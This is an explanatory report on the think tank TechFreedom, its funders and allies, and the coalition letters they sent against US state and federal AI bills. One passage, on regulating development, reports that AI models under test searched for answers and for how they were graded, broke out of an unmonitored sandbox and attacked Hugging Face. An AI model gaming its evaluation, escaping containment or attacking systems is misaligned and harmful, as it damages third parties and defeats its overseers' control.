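# TechFreedom and its allies in the opposition to AI regulation

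## What TechFreedom is and who its allies are

TechFreedom is a small nonprofit think tank in Washington, D.C., that works on technology law and policy. It argues for light-touch regulation of artificial intelligence, in which government relies on existing laws and voluntary standards and adds a rule only where those leave a concrete harm uncovered. It also wants one national rule for AI instead of a different rule in each state. Both positions are contested. States have been writing their own AI laws, California and Colorado among the first, while Congress has argued over whether to write a national law and whether to stop the states.

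TechFreedom has opposed several AI bills alongside libertarian or free-market think tanks, trade associations funded by technology companies, and a national activist network. Its allies vary from bill to bill, and on some questions they include civil liberties groups that few people would consider opponents of AI regulation.

### History, staff and money

Berin Szóka, a telecommunications and internet lawyer, founded TechFreedom after the closure of the Progress & Freedom Foundation, a market-oriented think tank where he had directed the Center for Internet Freedom. Lawfare's *Berin Szóka* dates the founding to 2010 and InfluenceWatch's *TechFreedom* to 2011. The difference is minor, since the foundation shut down at the end of September 2010 and TechFreedom's launch article, the Washington Examiner's *TechFreedom* (2011), appeared in January 2011. The article replied to Lawrence Lessig,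 a Harvard law professor who had warned that cyberspace, left to itself, would become a tool of control. TechFreedom's founders thought that technology tends to give people more choice and power.

The outlook has not changed much since. Szóka told InsideSources in 2019 that his "lodestar" was Virginia Postrel's book *The Future and Its Enemies*, which he summed up as saying that we are better off not trying to put the future in a tidy box. The mission statement on TechFreedom's *About* page expresses nearly the same view, promising simple rules "that focus on clear harms".

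In the same interview Szóka said "we're not an advocacy shop" and compared the group to a public interest law firm. The comparison fits much of its work, such as comments to agencies, testimony and amicus briefs (filings in a court case by someone who is not a party). But the group also organises letters against bills, which is advocacy in the ordinary sense. The Global Network Initiative's *TechFreedom* page describes it as a "think tank and advocacy organization" and records that it joined the network in 2025.

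TechFreedom is libertarian but not Republican. Szóka told InsideSources that "the last straw" was a House hearing in April 2018, which Republican members spent complaining that social media companies censored them. He concluded that the party was lost. According to Tech Policy Press' *Berin Szóka*, he now works from Europe and is writing a doctoral thesis on the far right's campaign against content moderation. TechFreedom and the Trump administration both want to override state AI laws, but that shared goal does not make TechFreedom an arm of the administration.

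TechFreedom had only 11 employees at the end of 2022, according to Intellispect, which compiles tax filings. Andy Jung, who came to TechFreedom as an intern during law school after working for software startups, writes much of its material on AI. The group's team page lists him as AI Policy Counsel, though Reason's *Andy Jung* page still listed him as associate counsel in August 2026. Ari Cohn, then free speech counsel, spoke for the group in its 2023 campaign against a bill on generative AI and online liability. TechFreedom also has personal ties to its allies. It hired its editor-in-chief, Jason Kuznicki, from the Cato Institute, and Adam Thierer, the last president of the Progress & Freedom Foundation, now writes on AI for the R Street Institute.

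According to the tax filings on ProPublica's *Techfreedom* page, the group took in $1.46 million in 2024, all of it from contributions, and spent $1.70 million, a little over 70% of it on pay. It had also run deficits in 2022 and 2023. Its net assets fell from $636,000 at the end of 2021 to $103,000 at the end of 2024, which would cover about three weeks of spending at the 2024 rate, so it depends heavily on new contributions.

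TechFreedom's donors are harder to identify, because US law does not require charities of this kind to publish donors' names. InfluenceWatch lists the Charles Koch Institute and the National Association of Broadcasters as donors in 2019, and adds that Stand Together Trust, which the industrialist Charles Koch founded, counts TechFreedom among the groups it supports. Kindora's *About Stand Together Chamber of Commerce*, another compilation of filings, lists a $40,000 grant from that organisation to TechFreedom in 2023, about 2.4% of TechFreedom's revenue that year.

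Google also names TechFreedom in its 2025 list of the outside groups that get the most substantial contributions from its US policy team. The list gives no amounts, and it is long and varied, including the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), the Center for Democracy and Technology, Public Knowledge and the Alvin Ailey Dance Foundation. KQED's description of TechFreedom as "a tech-funded think tank" is therefore accurate, but the public documents don't show whether technology companies supply a twentieth of the budget or most of it. Even that figure alone would not show whether donors changed the group's opinions or supported opinions it already held, though Szóka, at least, held his views before TechFreedom existed.

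### What TechFreedom argues about AI

In March 2025, TechFreedom responded to the federal government's request for advice on an AI Action Plan, a statement of national priorities for the technology. Its four recommendations remain the most concise account of its position.

It wrote that the plan should begin by dispelling the "myth" that AI is unregulated. Fraud carried out with a chatbot is still fraud, so the Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, can use their existing powers against AI practices that harm consumers. The second recommendation, which follows from this, is to take a light-touch approach and enforce existing laws before writing new ones.

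The third was to encourage open models, which anyone can download and modify. TechFreedom wanted agencies to judge them by marginal risk, meaning the danger and benefit they add compared with closed models or other technology. Under this test, an open model's ability to explain something dangerous doesn't count against it if a search engine already explains it equally well. The case for openness is weaker when a model can do something that the alternatives can't.

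Finally, on free speech, TechFreedom holds that the First Amendment protects AI companies as well as their users, and that the government should not define which outputs are "ideological" or biased, because any such definition is a political judgement about content. It says people worried about accuracy should look to competition and to standards that firms adopt for themselves. TechFreedom gave this advice to an administration that had complained of ideological bias in AI, which is some evidence that the group does not just tell its audience what it wants to hear.

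In *Comments of TechFreedom*, submitted to a House working group on privacy, Jung (2025) wrote that Congress should regulate AI firms' use of data only insofar as it causes "concrete harms", weighed against innovation, national security and competitiveness. This standard is workable for privacy or fraud, where an agency or a court can respond after someone is hurt. It is much less clear how to apply it to a catastrophe that has not happened yet. TechFreedom also signed a coalition letter that dismissed mass-casualty harms as "theoretical" in opposing SB 1047, California's 2024 bill on safety duties for developers of the largest models. The two camps disagree mostly about whether the law should wait for harm to become concrete, which supporters of safety laws think would defeat the purpose.

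TechFreedom itself pointed to a second weakness in the claim that existing law already addresses most of the problem. In later comments to the White House science office, it observed that the FTC has settled every AI-related case it has brought, so courts have never worked through the doctrine and it is "hard to know with any certainty" how the agency's authority applies to AI. The group proposed that the FTC publish guidance and that the government set up a regulatory sandbox, which gives developers leeway to experiment while consumer protection law stays in force. *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* (Jung, 2026) noted in June that the FTC still had not issued a policy statement on AI that a presidential order had required by March.

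### The allies and who pays for them

An organisation's type affects how its position can be read. A trade association speaks for its dues-paying members, so its position is roughly what they want. A think tank claims to have reached its conclusions independently. That claim has value only if donors did not determine the conclusions, so the donors' identity matters far more than it does for an open lobby. Activist networks claim to speak for citizens, which raises the question of who organises and funds those citizens.

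**Think tanks.** The Cato Institute is the best-known libertarian think tank in Washington. Its position on AI is close to TechFreedom's, though it does not oppose all legislation. After the November elections, Londono argued in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* (2026) that the prospect of a presidential veto gave Congress a reason to pass light-touch rules that address core concerns. The R Street Institute also favours free markets, and can be blunter. In its *The Sanders-Casar “Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act” is AI Authoritarianism* (2026), Thierer and Nicholas Thielman attacked a bill to outlaw superintelligent AI as among the most radical interventions ever proposed in American legislation. R Street received $100,000 from Stand Together Chamber of Commerce in 2024, according to Kindora.

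The Abundance Institute is more inclined to draft alternatives. Its comments on the AI Action Plan (Abundance Institute, 2025) described two laws. A "negative liability" law would limit what developers of general-purpose models owe for damage that third parties do with them. A safe harbour law would exempt developers from other state and federal requirements if they followed a set of light-touch practices. Both would be new AI statutes, so light-touch regulation can mean passing laws, provided that they reduce developers' legal exposure.

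The Competitive Enterprise Institute (CEI), another libertarian group, has the best-documented corporate funding of the four. In 2021, Gizmodo's *Here's Who Funds the Tech Think Tanks* reported past donations to CEI of between $25,000 and $50,000 from Facebook and Google, and $15,000 from Amazon. Amazon told the New York Times that the money was meant to advance policy objectives "aligned with our interests". The Tech Transparency Project's *Google and the Koch Network* found that CEI was one of at least 32 policy groups and universities that had received money from both Google and the Koch network since 2010. All four think tanks are on Google's 2025 list.

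**Trade associations.** NetChoice counts Alphabet (Google's parent company), Meta and X among its members. Issue One's *New tax documents detail how Big Tech underwrites advocacy efforts* traced $580,000 from NetChoice in 2024 to Patriot Voices, a conservative nonprofit that was fighting a bill on children's online safety. The grant made up more than three quarters of what Patriot Voices raised that year. It shows how an industry can fund advocacy aimed at lawmakers through a lesser-known group, though it had nothing to do with AI and no comparable grant to TechFreedom has come to light.

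The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), which represents Amazon, Apple, Meta and Google, operates on a much larger scale than any think tank discussed here. Brookings, which is itself on Google's list, cites a report that CCIA spent over $24 million on advertising against a single antitrust bill, about fourteen times TechFreedom's total spending in 2024. Pluribus News' *How Big Tech leverages its influence in statehouses* reports that at least a dozen such groups also work in the states, alongside their members' own lobbyists.

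Chamber of Progress is harder to classify. Adam Kovacevich, a former policy lead at Google, founded it, and its corporate partners in 2021 included Amazon, Facebook, Google and Uber. Gizmodo noted that Kovacevich had declined to disclose what they pay. Yet the group presents itself as centre-left, and a notice in its *Tech Coalition Urges Newsom to Veto AI Bill* (2024) states that the partners have neither a vote nor a veto over its positions. That may well be true, but partners who dislike those positions can still stop paying, so the rule is weaker evidence of independence than it seems. The group gives a coalition access to Democrats, whom Cato or CEI would find harder to persuade.

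**Activist networks.** Charles and David Koch founded Americans for Prosperity, which organises conservative and libertarian activists across the country. In its comments on the AI Action Plan, Americans for Prosperity (2025) warned against copying the European Union and pointed to more than 700 AI bills in Congress and the states in the previous year. It is the only ally here missing from Google's list. Gizmodo claimed that technology companies funded every signer of a 2021 letter against two antitrust bills, then conceded in its entry on Americans for Prosperity that the group had no outright ties to those companies. Technology money therefore cannot explain the whole alliance. Koch money, which has also gone to TechFreedom, R Street and CEI, explains some of the rest, as does agreement about markets.

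### Preemption, Section 230 and joint letters

These groups write constantly about federal preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law. It is routine in American regulation. Jung lists pharmaceuticals, banking, air transport and car safety among the industries where federal statutes override state ones. Congress can preempt state law expressly, by writing into a statute what states may no longer do. The draft Great American AI Act of June 2026, for example, would bar states for three years from regulating the development of AI models but leave them free to regulate how people use the finished products. Preemption can also be implied, when a state rule conflicts with a federal one or when federal regulation occupies the whole field.

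Jung thinks that another bill, the Future of AI Innovation Act, could work in this last way, by having a federal centre help agencies develop voluntary best practices. That looks optimistic, because courts usually infer that Congress has occupied a field from dense and binding rules.

Section 230 is the 1996 law that protects online services from most liability for content that others provide. Its practical value is that a website that can invoke it gets a lawsuit dismissed early. Under a looser standard, such as a duty to act reasonably, the site might still win, but only after paying for the litigation. Szóka made this point to InsideSources, adding that no service can review millions of comments the way a newspaper reviews letters to the editor. Section 230 also blocks conflicting claims under state law, which makes it a preemption statute. TechFreedom relied on this in 2023, when Cohn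 argued that removing the protection wherever generative AI is involved would give state legislatures a way to attack speech they dislike.

The alliances are easiest to see in joint public letters to lawmakers. One group drafts a letter and circulates it, the others decide whether to sign, and someone publishes it with a press release. Signing takes little effort, which is how an organisation with about a dozen staff can appear in so many coalitions. The 2021 antitrust letter had 13 signers, including TechFreedom, R Street, CEI, NetChoice, CCIA, Chamber of Progress and Americans for Prosperity. Much of the present coalition was therefore in place before AI became its subject.

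A signature is evidence that an organization agrees with one text. The ACLU and Americans for Prosperity both signed TechFreedom's 2023 letter on Section 230 and AI, but this doesn't show that they agree about regulation in general. A missing signature is even weaker evidence of an organization's views. Cato did not sign the 2021 letter, but it may have objected to a sentence, preferred to publish under its own name, or never received the draft.

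## The letters TechFreedom organised and signed

TechFreedom has signed at least three joint letters against AI bills, sent to the Senate in 2023, California's governor in 2024 and New York's legislative leaders in 2025. It organised the Senate letter and brought in the ACLU and other civil liberties groups. None of those groups signed the two state letters, whose other signers were mostly trade and business associations. The Senate bill concerned liability for speech, a central concern of civil liberties groups, while the state bills put safety duties on AI developers.

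### The 2023 letter on Section 230 and generative AI

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the No Section 230 Immunity for AI Act (S. 1993) in June 2023. The bill would have removed Section 230's protection against any civil claim or criminal charge over conduct that "involves the use or provision" of generative AI. Their main example, in the Office of Senator Josh Hawley's *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan Legislation to Protect Consumers* (2023), was the deepfake, a lifelike false image of a real person. They wanted victims to be able to sue the companies whose tools make such images, and Hawley warned against repeating with AI the mistakes Congress had made with social media. They had a point, since the right to sue whoever typed the prompt is of little use to a victim who can't find that person.

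In December Hawley prepared to "hotline" the bill, which means asking every senator in advance whether they would object to passing it without a vote. TechFreedom responded with a letter to the Senate's two party leaders, dated 11 December. *Industry and Civil Society Groups Unite Against Bill Undermining Section 230* (2023), by the law firm Akin Gump, credits TechFreedom as the organiser. Fourteen organisations signed. They included the free-market groups Americans for Prosperity, R Street, CEI and the Taxpayers Protection Alliance, and the industry groups Chamber of Progress, CCIA and the Software & Information Industry Association. Four civil liberties groups signed: the ACLU, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), the Center for Democracy and Technology and the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression. The Association of Research Libraries and the Copia Institute also signed,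 as did one person from the American Action Forum, as an individual. TechFreedom's press release leaves out CCIA, so the letter is the better record of who signed.

TechFreedom's *S. 1993, “No Section 230 Immunity for AI Act”* (2023) mainly objects to the bill's definition of generative AI. The bill covered any AI system "capable of generating novel" content from prompts or other data that a person provides. The signers pointed out that autocomplete fits this description and that grammar checkers may too. They also noted that the bill didn't require the AI tool to have contributed to what made the content unlawful. If a user accepted a suggested word while writing a libellous post, the site could lose its protection for the whole post.

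Many sites also use AI to recommend and moderate posts, so the exception could cover content that users wrote without AI. A site has no reliable way to tell which posts its own tools helped write, because users can save a tool's output and paste it in later. The signers concluded that a site would have to drop its AI tools or risk a lawsuit over every post, which would come close to repealing Section 230.

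That conclusion assumes that judges would read "involves" as broadly as possible, and they might not. A site that loses immunity might still win in court. But settling what "involves" means would take years of the litigation that Section 230 is meant to spare websites. So the objection to the definition is good even if the prediction of near-total repeal is too strong.

The signers found it stranger that S. 1993 took Section 230's protection away from services that host content but not from people who repost it. If Section 230 does cover a chatbot's answers, as the bill's supporters feared, someone could manipulate ChatGPT into defaming a neighbour and repost the result with immunity, while OpenAI faced the lawsuit.

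S. 1993 would also have weakened the legal protection for content moderation. Courts dismiss most lawsuits over removed posts under the broader of Section 230's two relevant provisions, and the bill would have removed that protection wherever AI was involved. The other provision protects removals made "in good faith". Good faith is a question of fact, so a judge can't easily settle it at the start of a case, and the signers doubted that anyone could establish the good faith of an AI system at all.

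S. 1993's effect on state law may have mattered most to the civil liberties groups. The signers cited a March 2023 Texas bill that would have made online services civilly liable for letting Texans see material that helped them obtain abortion drugs. Section 230 would have blocked that law, but under S. 1993 Texas could have enforced it against any service that offered generative AI tools or used them to moderate content.

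The letter did not ask Congress to give AI companies immunity for what their models write. The signers acknowledged that supporters of Section 230 disagree about whether the law protects such output, and that the legislators who wrote it think it doesn't. Because the letter left that question open, the ACLU and Americans for Prosperity could both sign it. A narrower bill, limited to content created by a company's own model, would have covered Hawley's deepfake example and avoided most of the letter's objections. Some of the fourteen signers might have supported it.

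Hawley asked the Senate for unanimous consent on 13 December, and Ted Cruz, a fellow Republican, objected. According to the Washington Examiner's *Hawley’s attempt to revoke Section 230 protections for AI blocked by Cruz* (2023), Cruz complained that no committee had considered the bill and warned that heavy-handed regulation could stifle innovation, but he also called Section 230 "too broad" and wanted to reform it. In his office's *Hawley’s Bipartisan AI Bill to Empower Parents to Hold Big Tech Accountable* (2023), Hawley replied that the bill would merely let parents sue technology companies on the same terms as anyone else. ProPublica's *S.1993* (2023) lists the bill's referral to the Commerce Committee, on the day it was introduced, as the last major action. The bill expired with that Congress.

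One objection is enough to defeat a request for unanimous consent, so the coalition needed only one senator. Whether the letter influenced Cruz is unknown. The fourteen organisations that signed it had also complained that the bill would cut short a necessary debate, but he could have noticed on his own that the bill had skipped committee.

### The 2024 letter against SB 1047

SB 1047, by the California state senator Scott Wiener, dealt with the safety of the models themselves. The final text, California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), covered models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations at a cost above $100 million, and some expensive modifications of them. The bill required developers, before training a model, to secure it against theft and misuse, be able to shut it down completely, and adopt a written safety protocol. Before release, they would have had to assess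 whether the model could cause or materially enable a "critical harm" and take reasonable care to prevent one. They could not release the model if an unreasonable risk remained. The bill also required them to hire an outside auditor every year from 2026 and report safety incidents to the state's Attorney General within 72 hours. For a model that cost $100 million in computing, the maximum civil penalty for a first violation would have been $10 million, and only if the violation caused actual harm or an imminent threat to public safety.

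"Critical harm" had four parts:

- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure;
- casualties or damage on the same scale from a model acting with little human oversight, in ways that would be crimes if a person did them;
- other grave harms of comparable severity.

The definition excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably get elsewhere. This exclusion resembles the marginal-risk test that TechFreedom recommended to the federal government seven months later.

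The letter asking Governor Gavin Newsom for a veto is dated 27 August 2024, a day before the Assembly passed the bill. Its eight signers were TechFreedom, R Street, NetChoice, Chamber of Progress, the startup advocacy group Engine, the Context Fund, the Bay Area Council and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group. Chamber of Progress announced it and NetChoice (2024) published a copy, but neither names a drafter. In R Street Institute's *Coalition Urges Governor Newsom To Consider Vetoing SB 1047* (2024), the signers regretted that the legislature had reduced CalCompute, a planned public computing cluster for researchers, to a feasibility study. This is an unusual complaint for TechFreedom and R Street, both free-market think tanks, and suggests that the signers compromised on the text.

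Their complaint about vague terms was the weakest part of the letter. The signers objected that a state agency could revise the definition of a covered model, and that the thresholds depended on "average market prices of cloud compute", which are hard to determine because large customers negotiate their own prices. They said this would leave developers "subject to regulatory whim". But the agency could change only the thresholds for computing power. The statute set the $100 million minimum, adjusted for inflation, and let developers make a reasonable estimate of their own costs. A developer could more fairly ask what "other grave harms" meant, or how much risk was "unreasonable". Wiener (2024), in *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047*, had already answered a similar complaint from a member of Congress, arguing that a legislature that waits for completely clear standards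 will never pass anything.

The signers also called the harms "entirely theoretical" because nobody had yet used a foundation model (a large general-purpose model) to cause mass casualties. That was true, but they quoted only the weapons part of the bill's definition and left out cyberattacks and autonomous conduct, for which $500 million in damage would have been enough. They also cited research finding that language models can't acquire new skills independently and so pose no existential threat. This was irrelevant to the bill, because it covered harms far short of human extinction and a person planning an attack doesn't need a model that learns by itself.

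Sunny Gandhi of Encode Justice, a youth-led group now called Encode, defended the bill that month in CalMatters' *California shouldn’t buy Big Tech talking point that AI regulation will hurt* (2024). Gandhi wrote that AI-made bioweapons and attacks on infrastructure were "real possibilities", and that the bill would hold companies such as Google and Meta to safety promises they had already made. Wiener could also cite OpenAI and Anthropic, which had themselves identified help with weapons as a potential threat from their models. This evidence did not show that a catastrophe was likely, but it did show that the developers took the danger seriously enough to test for it, which is hard to reconcile with calling it "entirely theoretical".

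Gandhi also blamed the opposition on Big Tech and on Silicon Valley enthusiasts who want AI to develop unchecked. That doesn't answer the signers' best argument, that a developer can't control what its users do.

Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September for reasons that overlap only slightly with the letter's. In the veto message, Newsom (2024) objected mainly that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, though smaller specialised ones might prove just as dangerous, and so could give the public a "false sense of security". That objection could justify regulating more models than SB 1047 did. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system was being used in a high-risk setting. He shared the eight groups' worry about innovation but rejected their view of the danger, writing that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe to occur" and disagreeing with "those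 who say there's no problem here to solve".

### Regulating development or misuse

The signers objected mainly that SB 1047 "regulates model development instead of misuse". They wanted laws that hold bad actors directly responsible. Their description of the bill is about half right. The duties before training did regulate development, but the ban on models with unreasonable risks applied only when a developer released a model or used it for something other than training or reasonable evaluation.

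The objection is appealing as a principle because the person who commits a crime with a tool is normally more to blame than its maker, and the maker of a general-purpose tool can't foresee all its uses. But punishing the criminal is a poor remedy after a mass-casualty attack, and the principle doesn't apply when a model does damage that nobody asked for.

That last case was hypothetical in 2024, but by the autumn of 2026 it had happened several times. *It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process* (MacCarthy and Beier, 2026) describes cyberattacks that AI companies' experiments caused over the summer, against firms such as Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, and against government websites in Australia and the United States. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI was testing unreleased models on cybersecurity challenges. Instead of solving the problems, the models looked online for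 the answers, and then for clues about how OpenAI was grading them. They were supposed to be confined to a sandbox, a closed environment without open internet access, but nobody was monitoring them and they had plenty of time and computing power to keep trying. Eventually they broke out and attacked Hugging Face's systems.

These incidents undermine the letter's alternative to the bill. There was no malicious user to hold responsible, and a rule that applied only on release would have applied too late, because the companies had not released the models. The incidents don't refute what the eight groups wrote about mass casualties, because they were not the kind of harm that SB 1047 named.

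MacCarthy and Beier conclude that policymakers should oversee the creation of scientifically based protocols for AI research. They reason that developers can't yet guarantee that a model will behave as intended, and that a capable enough model might escape even the best sandbox anyone can build. It would be safer to postpone dangerous experiments until the controls improve, but a company that does this alone risks losing permanently to its competitors, so all of them continue.

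TechFreedom's side can reasonably reply that the Hugging Face attack looks like ordinary carelessness, since MacCarthy and Beier themselves say that better controls, some already available, might have contained the models. A victim of carelessness can sue under existing negligence law. This reply holds unless the next escape does something irreversible, and the incidents make that possibility harder to dismiss as theoretical.

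SB 1047 would have been only a partial remedy. Its duties to plan for shutdown and manage development risks would have applied, but its main prohibition exempted reasonable evaluation, and lawyers could argue about whether an unmonitored test was reasonable. Its reporting rule fits the facts better, because it covered a model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user" if this demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. OpenAI might well have had to notify the Attorney General within three days.

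### Two 2024 letters without TechFreedom

TechFreedom's allies also wrote letters about AI that year without it. ALEC Action (2024), the advocacy arm of a network of conservative state legislators, gives 14 June as the date of an earlier letter on SB 1047. Neil Chilson, head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute, is listed first among the letter's ten signers, who also include Thierer of R Street and people from CEI and the Center for Data Innovation.

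The June signers were criticising a draft that the legislature later softened, and some of their points are more specific than those in the August letter. In the copy that the International Center for Law & Economics published, they argued that the threat of liability would in effect gradually phase out open-source AI near the frontier. They also objected to the cost threshold because computing gets cheaper. A company that trained a model for just over $100 million would face regulation indefinitely, while a competitor could train one six months later for less and face none. This objection is closer to Newsom's reason for the veto than anything in the letter that TechFreedom signed, although Newsom worried that dangerous models would escape the law, while the June signers worried that it would be unfair to the companies it covered.

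R Street also led a letter to the House task force on AI, with Americans for Prosperity, CEI, the Taxpayers Protection Alliance and other free-market groups. R Street Institute's *A Pro-Innovation Framework for Artificial Intelligence (AI)* calls on lawmakers to use existing authorities before creating new ones, citing AI fraud and the FTC as an example. The letter also proposes an "Innovator's Presumption", under which the law would treat innovation as innocent until proven guilty. TechFreedom didn't sign, but disagreement is unlikely to be the reason, since it made the same argument about existing authorities with the same example in 2025. Chamber of Progress and NetChoice didn't sign this letter either.

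### New York's RAISE Act and California's SB 53

In 2025 the coalition came together again to oppose New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. On 12 May, TechFreedom, R Street, NetChoice, Chamber of Progress and Engine, which had all signed the SB 1047 letter, joined CCIA, the Software & Information Industry Association and the Business Software Alliance in a letter to the legislature's leaders. Chilson also signed, but in a personal capacity and not on behalf of the Abundance Institute. In its comments on the bill, CCIA (2025) links to the letter as a Chamber of Progress coalition letter, which suggests that Chamber of Progress organised it. Only R Street and Chamber of Progress joined TechFreedom on this letter and both earlier ones.

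Much of R Street Institute's *Opposing Assembly Bill A. 6453 / S. 6953 (RAISE Act)* (2025) repeats the case against SB 1047. The signers objected to yearly audits, to rules that apply before a model's release, and to liability for what third parties do with a model. They compared this liability to blaming a carmaker for every accident. The comparison weakens their objection to pre-release rules, because carmakers have to meet federal safety standards before they sell a car. A newer argument was that New York would be regulating developers nationwide. The signers also asked why, if models are so dangerous, the bill exempted Empire AI, the state's own university research project. This time, their proposed alternatives included support for research on AI safety and alignment.

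They did not stop the bill. It passed both houses, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December 2025 after negotiations over its terms, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025). In *With the RAISE Act, New York Aligns With California on Frontier AI*, Phillips-Robins and Singer (2026) found that the act largely converges with SB 53, California's replacement for the vetoed SB 1047.

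Newsom had signed SB 53 in September, according to the Office of the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025). It is a much milder law. Developers with frontier models and more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it, but they choose the standards themselves. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection calls the approach "very light-touch" in its legislative analysis, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025).

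Chamber of Progress opposed SB 53 anyway. CCIA, the California Chamber of Commerce and TechNet, another industry association, opposed it unless amended. They complained that the revenue threshold did not address "the very real risks posed by small but malicious models". CCIA had not signed the 2024 letter that called such harms theoretical, but it had joined TechFreedom against the RAISE Act four months earlier. TechFreedom, NetChoice and R Street are not among the registered opponents of SB 53, and no joint letter against it with TechFreedom's signature has been found.

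Opponents did get changes to SB 53. To meet their concerns, the legislature narrowed some kinds of reportable incident to those that cause harm, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. A developer that loses control of a model must now report it as a loss-of-control incident only if someone dies or suffers bodily injury. The attack on Hugging Face, one of the later testing incidents, would probably not have qualified, though SB 1047's broader wording might well have covered it.

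TechFreedom has written other letters on AI since 2024, but not with these allies. In October 2024 TechFreedom and several legal scholars wrote a letter opposing the NO FAKES Act, a federal bill on digital replicas of people's voices and likenesses. In March 2026 TechFreedom published its own open letter asking the FTC to take public comments before finalising its policy statement on AI. There is no known joint letter or brief on AI from TechFreedom and the Cato Institute. The closest thing to a joint letter with the Abundance Institute is the New York letter, which Chilson signed as an individual.

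## Federal preemption: a shared aim and separate letters

Opponents of AI regulation have been fighting state bills one at a time, which is slow, and they lost in New York. Federal preemption would spare them most of that work. TechFreedom and most of its allies want Congress to override state AI laws, but TechFreedom is missing from three prominent lists of groups that backed preemption or related legislation in 2025 and 2026.

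### The case for one national rule

TechFreedom made its case for federal preemption in April 2025 comments to the House privacy working group. Jung argued that companies offer AI services nationwide, so one state's rule in effect binds companies everywhere, and that obligations from several states pile up and may conflict. Jung's main example was California, where eighteen AI laws took effect in January 2025 alone. The Attorney General and state agencies share enforcement, and some of the laws also let victims sue.

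Jung also doubted that states can keep up with such fast-changing technology. Under a federal law, expert regulators with a national view would make policy instead of local officials, juries and elected state judges. This fits awkwardly with TechFreedom's preference for existing law, because judges and juries apply much of that law.

Jung's proposed solution was a comprehensive federal privacy law that would override state AI rules, including those on automated decisions. The scope of the override is unclear, because Jung wrote in one place of preempting state "privacy frameworks for AI" and elsewhere of preempting state AI frameworks in general. The narrow reading would replace state privacy rules with a federal one, while the broad reading would also override state laws on deepfakes or catastrophic risk, which a privacy law would hardly address.

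Jung's claim that AI firms are subject to hundreds of state laws overstates the patchwork. Fu and Phillips-Robins (2025), in *When Should Congress Preempt State AI Law?*, cite a count of 107 AI laws that 41 states passed in 2024, most of them narrow. Twenty-two states banned the use of AI to make child sexual abuse material or other nonconsensual sexual images, and a company can obey all 22 bans by refusing to make such images anywhere. Sixteen states set up bodies to study AI in government and society. Only Colorado had passed a broad law with extensive duties for developers. Fu and Phillips-Robins concluded that conflicting state laws on model development were a plausible threat but not yet a real one. California and New York have since passed laws on frontier models, but the two are largely consistent.

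### The moratorium and the missing federal standard

On 22 May 2025 the House passed the moratorium as part of a large budget bill. *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium* (Frazier and Thierer, 2025) explained that it would bar states and cities for ten years from enforcing laws that specifically targeted AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems. They could still enforce laws that treated AI like any other technology doing a comparable job. For example, they could enforce a general ban on deceptive business practices, but might not be able to enforce an impact assessment requirement that applied only to companies using AI.

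The main objection was that Congress would forbid the states to protect people without protecting them itself. Fu and Phillips-Robins found that Congress does not typically preempt state law without replacing it with federal law. When Vermont required labels on genetically modified food, for example, Congress overrode the state and wrote a weaker national labelling standard. They added that, under a Supreme Court ruling, Congress may not bar states from legislating in a field unless it also creates a federal scheme that regulates private actors there. A moratorium without such a scheme might therefore have faced a serious legal challenge.

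Frazier and Thierer replied that general laws would still cover many of the harms, and that Congress had limited state laws before without creating a new federal regime. In the 1990s it restricted state barriers to telecommunications and state taxes that singled out internet commerce. These precedents are weaker than they look, because telecommunications already had a specialised federal regulator, which AI does not, and blocking a discriminatory state tax doesn't remove anyone's safety protections.

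Fu and Phillips-Robins do not reject preemption altogether. They think the case for it is strongest in AI model development, a national market with large economies of scale where the federal government is building expertise. Many uses of AI, such as evaluating mortgage applications, fall in areas that states have long regulated. Congress could preempt state rules on development and leave rules on use to the states.

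The moratorium's supporters had put it in a budget reconciliation bill because the Senate can pass such bills by a simple majority, while most others need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster. Everything in a reconciliation bill must have a real effect on the budget, so senators rewrote the moratorium to tie it to broadband funding. The Senate still voted 99–1 to remove it. The Center for Data Innovation's *Loss of AI Moratorium Means No Guardrails Against Costly State AI Laws* (2025) gives the date of the removal as 1 July.

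The moratorium's defeat probably didn't reflect almost unanimous opposition to preemption. The Center for American Progress (2025), a liberal think tank suspicious of the industry's motives, blamed the defeat on how the moratorium was drafted to fit the reconciliation rules, and pointed out that Senator Ted Cruz had already pledged to reintroduce the proposal.

### Three lists without TechFreedom

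Cruz, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, had promoted the moratorium there. The committee's *List of Supporting Organizations* has 41 entries, including Google, Meta, the Meat Institute and a single entry for nearly 200 local and state chambers of commerce.

Cruz unveiled the SANDBOX Act in September 2025. *US Senator Ted Cruz Proposes Program to Waive Federal Regulations* (Hendrix and Lennett, 2025) reports that the bill would let AI developers apply for waivers from federal regulations while they test products or offer them temporarily. The Senate Commerce Committee's *List of Supporting Organizations of Sen. Cruz’s AI Framework* names 25 supporters of the bill and of Cruz's broader plan for AI legislation.

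The remaining document, Americans for Prosperity's *Urging Federal Preemption of Certain State Laws and Regulations* (2026), is a joint letter to Congress dated 28 January. Its 43 signers asked Congress to temporarily preempt certain AI-specific state laws while it worked out a national framework.

| Organisation | Moratorium list | SANDBOX Act list | January 2026 letter |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
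| TechFreedom | No | No | No |
| Chamber of Progress | No | No | No |
| Cato Institute | Yes | No | No |
| R Street Institute | No | No | Yes |
| CEI | No | No | Yes |
| CCIA | No | No | Yes |
| Abundance Institute | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| NetChoice | Yes | Yes | Yes |
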